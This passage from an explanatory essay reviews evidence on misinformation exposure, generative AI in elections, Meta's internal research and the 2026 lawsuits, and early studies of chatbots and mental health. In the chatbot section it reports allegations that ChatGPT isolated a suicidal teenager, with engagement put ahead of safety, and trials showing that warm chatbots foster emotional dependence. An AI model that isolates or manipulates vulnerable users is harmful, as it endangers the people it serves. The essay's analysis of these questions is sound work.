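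Even the low averages overstate what a typical person sees. Around the 2016 election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites, so on average each of them saw about 400 times as many such links as each of the other users. Budak and colleagues argue that these heavy consumers mostly seek the material out. After the far-right site Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites.

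Researchers can also overestimate exposure to misinformation if they count shares instead of views. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

Most of these studies classify whole websites as untrustworthy, which counts their accurate articles as false and misses false articles elsewhere. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) could judge individual posts. As part of the collaboration with Meta, they analysed about one billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. About 12.1 million of these were reshared at least 100 times, and fact-checkers had rated around 114,000 of those (just under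 1%) false.

About 1% of Facebook users accounted for most reshares of misinformation, and those who spread it tended to be older and more conservative. False posts spread more slowly than other posts, through long chains of friends. González-Bailón and colleagues think this was mainly because of Facebook's rules. The company reduced the visibility of pages and groups that repeatedly posted false content, but didn't apply the same penalty to individual users, who started 89% of the false posts in the sample.

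Views of widely shared false posts fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election, when interest in politics should have been growing. They jumped the day after the vote, fell, and rose again in December as Meta withdrew its emergency measures. The researchers believe moderation is the simplest explanation, but they could not test it. Meta did not give the academics the further details they requested about its measures.

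Exposure may have been low partly because Facebook was suppressing false posts. If so, the low figures are poor evidence that exposure would stay low without moderation. The count is also incomplete, because most posts had no rating and Meta exempted politicians' claims on their own pages from fact-checking.

### Exposure times effect

In a 2024 study published in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of COVID-19 vaccine stories from both how many people saw them and how persuasive they were. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. The researchers randomly assigned thousands of survey participants to see headlines from a set of 130 and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine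 was bad for people's health. The researchers used that finding to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

average change per user = (views ÷ users) × effect per view

Most of the figures here come from CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views among about 233 million American Facebook users, an average of 0.037 views per user. Seeing false claims lowered people's intention to vaccinate by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives a drop of about 0.056 percentage points per user, close to the 0.05 that Allen and her colleagues estimated link by link.

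Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine did less damage per view than flagged ones, but people saw them hundreds of millions of times. They lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged stories did. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Its headline was accurate and mentioned that health officials were investigating the cause, but it encouraged readers to blame the vaccine. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Even if each view lowered intentions by only 0.5 points, a third of the effect of a flagged falsehood, this headline would have lowered them by 0.12 points per user, about twice the effect of all the flagged links.

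The size of the harm is less certain than the ratio. Participants reported their intentions in a survey, and the effects on those intentions may fade before people book an appointment. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that a single exposure to true or false vaccine information did not significantly change people's willingness to vaccinate. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, judges the average effect on intentions to be small. If every effect were half as large, the total harm would halve, but unflagged stories would still do 46 times as much harm as flagged ones. Allen's team estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical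 content.

The ratio has a different weakness. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the data covered links but left out videos, photos and text posted directly on Facebook. González-Bailón and colleagues found that ordinary users started most of the posts rated false, and most posts by users contain no link. Allen's team may therefore have missed much of the outright false content on Facebook, and an unknown amount of milder scepticism.

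People also disagree about whether the *Tribune* story counts as misinformation. Brendan Nyhan, one of Budak's co-authors, told the Pulitzer Center that calling the story misinformation isn't useful. Misinformation is rare if the term is defined narrowly. An earlier study found that fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. A definition broad enough to include the *Tribune* headline would make misinformation common, but a regulator who wanted to remove it would have to suppress accurate reporting by a mainstream newspaper.

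### What an average can hide

Ecker, Tay and colleagues argue in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* that misinformation is a substantial part of what people encounter and can change their beliefs and behaviour for the worse. Altay and Mercier (2026) reply in *Misinformation is a symptom* that misinformation affects which false beliefs people adopt, but that this does not mean it causes behaviour such as refusing a vaccine. In their view, mistrust and polarization make people receptive to falsehoods.

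That argument is about confounding. It is strong against studies that only find more vaccine refusal among people who read anti-vaccine posts, but weaker against Allen's experiments, because they assigned headlines to participants at random. Those experiments measured only vaccination intentions, though, so they don't establish what causes people to refuse vaccines.

Both sides have reason to worry about small groups. Budak and colleagues, who think the general alarm is overstated, cite "worrying evidence" linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers. Researchers can learn almost nothing about such events from an average. Suppose 50 million people see a false rumour and it moves one in a million of them to violence. There would be 50 attackers, but an experiment with 5,000 participants would almost certainly find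 no effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a platform's possible role in a self-reinforcing change to that of a match on dry tinder, whose contribution is difficult to identify once the fire is burning.

People in poorer countries may see more misinformation than the average figures indicate, because most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues report that Facebook spent 3.2 million hours in 2020 on work against false or misleading content, only 13% of them outside the United States. As of 2021 it offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in 70. Budak and colleagues expect people outside the West to see more false content, but they lack the data to confirm it. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that platforms have been withdrawing researchers' access to data, particularly in the Global South.

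*What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* describes an alarming example from Samoa, where two children died in July 2018 after nurses mixed a measles vaccine with the wrong substance. Anti-vaccine campaigners became more active on Facebook, and measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%. An outbreak the following year killed 83 people in a population of about 200,000. The two children's deaths would have frightened parents even without Facebook, so nobody can tell how many of the 83 deaths the campaign caused. But a small effect on coverage can lead to deaths when a disease spreads this easily, and no study of average American users would have detected the danger.

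### The forecasts about AI and elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, would make misinformation much worse. The World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's most severe threat over the next two years, according to the Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations) of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. These predictions could soon be tested, because nearly half the world's population could vote during 2023 and 2024.

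Simon and Altay (2025) collected the results in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They had reason to welcome them, since they had already argued that such fears were overblown (Simon et al., 2023).

| Place | What researchers or companies counted | AI-generated share or number |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
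| European Union and France | The same, in both elections combined | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers had rated | Less than 1% |

Some incidents were serious. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording suggested that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud. The candidate lost, but pro-Russian sentiment and distrust of institutions were already widespread, and the recording's effect is unknown.

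Simon and Altay think the forecasters overestimated how much the supply of misinformation matters. Falsehoods were already easy to make, and a real photograph with a false caption often works as well as a deepfake. Someone who produces more of them still has to reach people and change their minds. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments found that, on average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on how Americans voted in general elections.

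The counts in the table mostly measure circulation, and only among items that somebody collected or checked. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) tried to build a database of AI use in American political communication and found just 71 examples. Platforms labelled some AI-made ads, but researchers could not search for the labels. They concluded that dismissing the threat was as premature as predicting disaster had been.

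Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed voters en masse, even poor data would have revealed it, for instance through large polling errors. This argument is persuasive against the prediction of a massive effect, but less so against an effect of half a percentage point, which would be hidden by ordinary polling error and could still decide a close election. They accept that they cannot rule out subtler effects.

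The alarm about 2024 was largely false, but the expected growth in supply came two years later. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Better detection might explain some of this more than 2,000-fold increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it. One ad showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America".

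Foreign operations also became more convincing. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets before OpenAI stopped them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested popular chatbots. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

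This is still evidence about supply. Ten days before the midterms, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect on the election was "yet to be seen". Paid ads do reach viewers, whereas a deepfake on an obscure account may never find any, but the older experiments give little reason to expect many of those viewers to change their vote. Inferring from 2024 that campaigns would make little use of AI would have been wrong by the next election, but the prediction that AI would change election results still lacks support.

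Warnings about AI deception may themselves have done some harm. During the 2024 campaign, people claimed that genuine photographs of crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI fakes. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that this followed months of warnings to expect a surge of AI deception. Such warnings can help politicians dismiss real evidence against them as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

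A government that took the forecasts seriously in 2023 had an option between banning political deepfakes and waiting. Babwah Brennen and colleagues propose that platforms' public archives of political ads include a searchable field recording whether an ad used AI. Such a rule would have imposed little burden if the forecasts proved wrong, and it would have given researchers a baseline for 2026.

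## Company research and court cases

Platforms could label AI-made ads in their archives because they already have the data. They also have much of the data missing from the other disputes. Meta can measure how long teenagers spend on Instagram, which teenagers themselves can only estimate. Meta also knows when each of its 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed took effect, but the public still does not. Platforms can also assign whole networks of friends to different versions of a product, which outside researchers can rarely do.

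Much of what outsiders know about the companies' own research has come from whistleblowers and lawsuits. This limited access is one reason the dispute has lasted so long, but better access would not end it, because a platform's logs don't record how a girl felt before she opened an account or how she would have fared without one.

### The leaked surveys

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents. Haidt and Rausch describe several of the surveys in them. In one survey, conducted in six countries, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram worsened their problems with body image, while 22% said it helped. In another, of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users.

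In 2023, Arturo Béjar, who had led research at Instagram, disclosed a survey of more than 200,000 users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week, and 28% said they had witnessed bullying.

Béjar's survey is the stronger evidence of harm because a girl can report that a stranger made a sexual advance without guessing about causes. A girl who blames Instagram for how she feels about her body has to guess how she would have felt without it. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey, but that is a smaller problem than reverse causation or confounding. The survey does not show how much such experiences contribute to depression.

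Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 81% said that social media worsened anxiety disorders in their patients. Clinicians know their patients well but rarely see teenagers who are doing fine, so their answers don't show how social media affects teenagers in general.

Leaked documents are not a fair sample of a company's research either. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers have reason to pick the most damaging ones, just as the company has reason to publish the most flattering.

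### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others.

The study became public through *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), the districts allege that Meta called off further work and did not publish the result. They say Meta decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One staff researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco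 companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, Stone wrote that the participants who felt better already believed Facebook was bad for them, and that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

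Participants' expectations can bias such a trial, but Stone's conclusion is too strong. The design of the deactivation experiment before the 2020 election should have reduced this bias, yet people who stayed off Facebook longer still felt slightly better. Stone's account also implies that Meta knows what participants believed beforehand. If only the people who expected to feel better did, Meta could support its case by publishing the data.

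The comparison with tobacco also goes too far. Stone pointed out that other researchers had published similar results, so Meta was not hiding a unique discovery. The underlying documents were not public when Reuters described the brief, so outsiders could not check how many people took part in the trial or how much better they felt. A small improvement in a small trial would have changed the published averages very little.

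### How a company can shape the evidence

A company can mislead the public without falsifying anything. Suppose a feature makes users worse off by 0.05 standard deviations, and a company runs ten trials, each with a typical error of about 0.05. By chance, some will show twice the real harm and others none. If the company publishes only the three most favourable trials, the average harm they show will be close to zero.

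Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies already influence science in this way and several others. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people to grieve, live longer and vote. Its employees also reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but the bans came during a surge in 2020 that would probably have subsided anyway. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no published study in which Facebook reported that a remedy for hate speech had failed. They think it more likely that the company tried several remedies and published the one that seemed to work.

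What a company chooses to measure can matter as much as what it chooses to publish. X, then called Twitter, tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misinformation, and found that people engaged less with a post once it had a note. But most sharing happens before a note appears, and later research that accounted for this delay detected no effect on overall spread.

Bak-Coleman and his co-authors also accuse Meta of using a lower standard of proof for benefits than for harms. Meta's researchers once reported a benefit to wellbeing using a significance threshold of 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. In the 2020 deactivation trial, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. Correcting for multiple tests raised it to 0.076, so the researchers did not count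 the result as significant.

The correction was sound, because a team that tests 61 outcomes should expect about three to pass the usual threshold by chance. The complaint about the looser standard for benefits is better founded. Someone who read only the conclusions of both studies would think Facebook has proven benefits and no political effects, even though the evidence for each was judged by a different standard.

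Funding can bias a field even if every scientist in it is honest. A company can fund researchers who already doubt that its product does harm, without interfering in their work. With more money, those researchers publish more, win promotion and train the next generation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite strong evidence of such bias from other industries. Reviews by researchers with funding from soda companies, for example, are much more likely than other reviews to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Their evidence on technology companies consists mostly of individual examples and leaks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer that much more suppressed research exists, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot determine how much.

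### The trials of 2026

Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of deliberately addicting children, and courts have been trying a few of them as test cases. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM said that a childhood addiction to social media had made her mental health worse. Her lawyers blamed design features, such as videos that play automatically, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

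In March, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July.

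New Mexico sued Meta under a 1970 consumer protection law, so its case concerned how the company had treated the public rather than one person's illness. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury phase ended in a $375 million judgment, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million, $420 million of which must fund treatment services for young people. The judge also ordered Meta to reduce addictive features, verify ages better and limit how its chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal.

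Meta received a much larger penalty in a separate New Mexico case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that a jury counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. At the maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed $219 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion in October, or about $570 per violation. The total depends on how the law counts violations, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how much harm Facebook did. Meta has said it will appeal this ruling too.

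Most of the other test cases have ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers with test cases settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

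The largest settlement came in August, days into a federal trial in California. Ruwitch (2026) explains in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that the states had accused Meta of designing its apps to be addictive to children and hiding risks it knew about. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that 52 attorneys general signed the deal, which guarantees $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Meta must limit teenagers' access at night, hide like counts by default and let them switch to a non-personalized feed.

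An independent auditor will be able to examine Meta's raw data and internal documents to check that the company complies. Researchers have sought this access for years, but the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public may never learn whether hiding like counts made teenagers happier.

### What a jury's finding establishes

In the Los Angeles case, all or most of the twelve jurors concluded, after hearing evidence from both sides, that the companies' negligence more likely than not contributed substantially to one woman's harm. They did not have to find that social media was the only cause or that she would have been healthy without it, and they did not have to estimate its effect on anyone else.

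One can therefore accept both the verdict and the small average effects in the research. The Melbourne cohort study estimated that using social media for more than two hours a day raised the risk of high depressive symptoms by 29%. If that estimate is entirely causal, then for every 100 light users with high symptoms, an otherwise identical group of heavier users would have 129. The extra use would account for only 29 of those 129 cases, or 22%. Knowing nothing else about a depressed heavy user, one would conclude that social media was probably not the reason.

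Heavy social media use would have to more than double the risk of depression before it was more likely than not to have caused a particular user's case. A British survey of 14-year-olds found a difference that large among girls, with a ratio of 2.65. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 62% of depression among the heaviest users. But the survey compared different girls at one point in time, so confounding probably explains some of the difference.

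A jury can also hear evidence that an average leaves out, such as when a girl's symptoms began, what she saw online and what else was happening in her life. These details can make a causal claim about her much more or less convincing than the average would suggest. They can also mislead, because a vivid story about a girl who used Instagram and became depressed would sound much the same if something else had caused her depression.

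A verdict or settlement is not a substitute for a study. A company may settle because the evidence is damning, or because settling costs less than years of trials and bad publicity. The lawsuits may be most useful to researchers for the documents they reveal, such as those on Project Mercury, which would probably still be secret if school districts had not sued.

### Minimum viable evidence

Lawsuits are a slow way to obtain data, and they usually begin after the alleged harm. Orben and Matias want to change what happens earlier. A summary by the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, describes the cycle that they think keeps governments waiting:

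1. Technology companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who lack money and data.
2. Those scientists cannot produce good causal evidence before the product changes.
3. Without that evidence, governments find it hard to regulate.
4. Companies that face little regulation have little reason to spend more on safety research.

Products may change every day or week and behave differently for each user. Matias says even a company's staff may not fully understand the product at any one time. Some executives have allegedly refused to fund much safety research without causal evidence of harm, while also declining to fund the studies that could provide that evidence.

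Orben and Matias propose registries where the public can report harms, much as drivers and police report car crashes. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a threshold that researchers and policymakers would set for beginning to test remedies. Researchers could, for example, test a feed that stops without first proving that infinite scrolling causes depression. A panel of experts or affected people could set the threshold, and less evidence would be required if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests.

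One objection is that secrecy is not evidence of harm. Companies withhold data to protect users' privacy, keep secrets from competitors and avoid lawsuits, and would do so even if their products were safe. How much a regulator can infer from secrecy depends on how common it is among makers of safe products.

Meta's refusal to share data should probably change our estimate of social media's harm very little, because secrecy is normal in the industry. Suppose 30 of 100 products are harmful, and companies withhold data on 90% of the harmful products and 80% of the safe ones. They would then be withholding data on 27 harmful products and 56 safe ones, so a product whose data is withheld would have a 33% chance of being harmful, barely more than the original 30%. If companies withheld data on only 30% of the safe products, the totals would be 27 harmful and 21 safe, and the chance would rise to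 56%.

However, the proposal does not depend on that inference, because its main purpose is to stop companies from benefiting when they withhold evidence that regulators need. It could also make secrecy more informative over time. If companies with safe products shared data to keep the higher threshold, those that still refused would look more suspicious, and the industry would move from the first case towards the second.

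Companies could respond by doing less internal research on harm, because the findings can end up in front of a jury. Four Meta employees have alleged that the company's lawyers told researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality products, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta said that any deletion of data was to protect minors' privacy. A rule that punished only concealment would give companies a reason not to look for harm, so regulation would have to treat failing to run safety tests as seriously as hiding them.

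The objection is strongest when the remedy is drastic. If a government banned a safe platform because its owner was secretive, teenagers would lose touch with friends. Testing a new feed on some users for a few months is much less disruptive, and researchers can stop the trial if people get worse. Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression in one experiment, which is a reason to test remedies before a law imposes them on everyone. Withheld data can justify such a test, but a ban needs evidence about the product itself.

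## Early evidence on harm from chatbots

As they did with social media, researchers are now asking whether heavy users of AI chatbots become lonelier or more depressed, and whether the chatbots are the cause. The UK government's review found no earlier review of how AI chat applications affect adolescents' mental health. The evidence consists of individual cases, company statistics, a few trials and some surveys.

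General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT mostly answer questions and help with work, but people also tell them about their problems. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, play a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems.

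### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had been struggling with his mental health, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

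Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. The settlement did not resolve whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

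Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died that spring. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people who loved him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety, as Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI expressed sympathy and acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In November 2025 it denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, arguing that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

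The chat records in such a case can show that a chatbot answered a boy in crisis badly, which is a serious fault in itself, but they can't show whether he would have lived without it. A growing number of cases doesn't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate either. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have told it how they felt.

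Other reports describe chatbots encouraging delusions. Bengio and colleagues judge that chatbot use may interact with existing mental health problems, but the evidence they cite is still emerging and includes isolated cases from the media.

The lawsuits have multiplied anyway. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed against the company over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, and Florida had already sued in June. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law helped file four of the private suits, after helping with a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have grouped many of these private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

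The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety that its products did not provide. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states can win without proving that the product made any particular person ill, so a verdict for them would provide little evidence of how often chatbots cause illness.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A further estimate was that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the first figure corresponds to

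0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

and the second to 560,000. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate figure from OpenAI, also 0.15%, for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The 1.2 million figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because OpenAI did not estimate how many of the same users would have been planning suicide without it. If 0.10% of users would have been, ChatGPT would account for 400,000 additional people a week. If 0.20% would have been, ChatGPT would have reduced the number by 400,000. Comparing users with people who don't use ChatGPT wouldn't settle the matter either, since people may open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis and nobody else is awake.

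The count is also uncertain. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who showed no signs of suicidal planning, it would produce about 800,000 false flags, two-thirds of the total. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can change the numbers considerably.

The figures are better evidence of how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches. If even a few hundred thousand people a week write to it while planning suicide, its replies matter, whatever brought them there. OpenAI reported at the same time that an updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer undesirable replies in sensitive conversations, but this does not measure what happened to the users.

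### Trials that compare one chatbot with another

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a topic (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked).

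On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialized slightly less with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

The most alarming result from a randomized trial of ChatGPT use was that people who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. This result is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. A man whose closest friend moved away during the trial might have chatted longer and felt lonelier because of the move.

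The comparisons between versions of ChatGPT have a subtler problem, which comes from adjusting for time spent. After that adjustment, people who spoke to it were slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed. But the voices also led people to chat for longer, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for typing. People in different groups who chatted for the same amount of time may therefore differ in other ways, so the adjustment loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

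Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, assigned the chatbot's personality instead. They altered the internal activity of an openly available model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval excludes an effect as large as the 0.060 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook. The estimate for social health, a combination of loneliness and social connection, was also close to zero (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10).

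The warm versions did make people more attached. Participants felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. But while people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues treat missing the AI more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence, and 23% of participants fitted that pattern. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who get a warm model rather than a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers over a month and is not a diagnosis. It could still matter over several years, but no trial has run that long.

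Participants assigned to discuss their feelings finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to debate British policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the political conversations helped people, rather than that the emotional ones harmed them, because the emotional group fared about the same as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. That explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the separate group.

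### Evidence of benefit

Some studies have found that chatbots help. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. But their longest study lasted a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a three-week trial of 183 people that compared daily chats with a companion to daily word games and found no overall effect on loneliness.

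These results may be consistent if a chat improves people's mood for an hour or two but changes little in their lives. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that participants felt better straight after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month and never showed up in their emotional health.

The largest benefits come from chatbots that clinicians design for treatment. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, in 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressed participants with access to Therabot had improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than those on a waiting list. Comparison with a waiting list makes a treatment look more effective, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored Therabot's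 messages for safety. The trial shows that a carefully supervised chatbot can probably help people with depression, but it is poor evidence that companion apps will do the same.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked dozens of AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the comparison group. The design copies that of the Facebook and Instagram deactivation study, which also gave its comparison group a short break.

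The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. People also reported more in-person contact, and they worked about as much as before. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The break had no significant effect on mood or wider wellbeing.

If the effect is real, AI can make people lonelier without acting as a companion, because it gives them fewer reasons to ask each other questions. A trial in which one person stops using AI would miss part of this effect, because colleagues whom AI users no longer ask also lose conversations.

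But the evidence is fragile. The p-value of 0.028 implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, and Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3. A quarter of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 14% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks, perhaps because the group giving up AI was due a much larger payment. If contented people were the most likely to leave the comparison group, giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. The researchers found similar results when they corrected for uneven dropout, but they could correct only for traits they had measured.

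Participants' answers two weeks later are another reason for caution. Those who had taken the longer break reported using AI much less than the comparison group did, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Some of this discrepancy may reflect use of other AI services, which the records did not cover. But if some participants exaggerated how much they had cut back, they might also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt.

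### Surveys and a year-long follow-up

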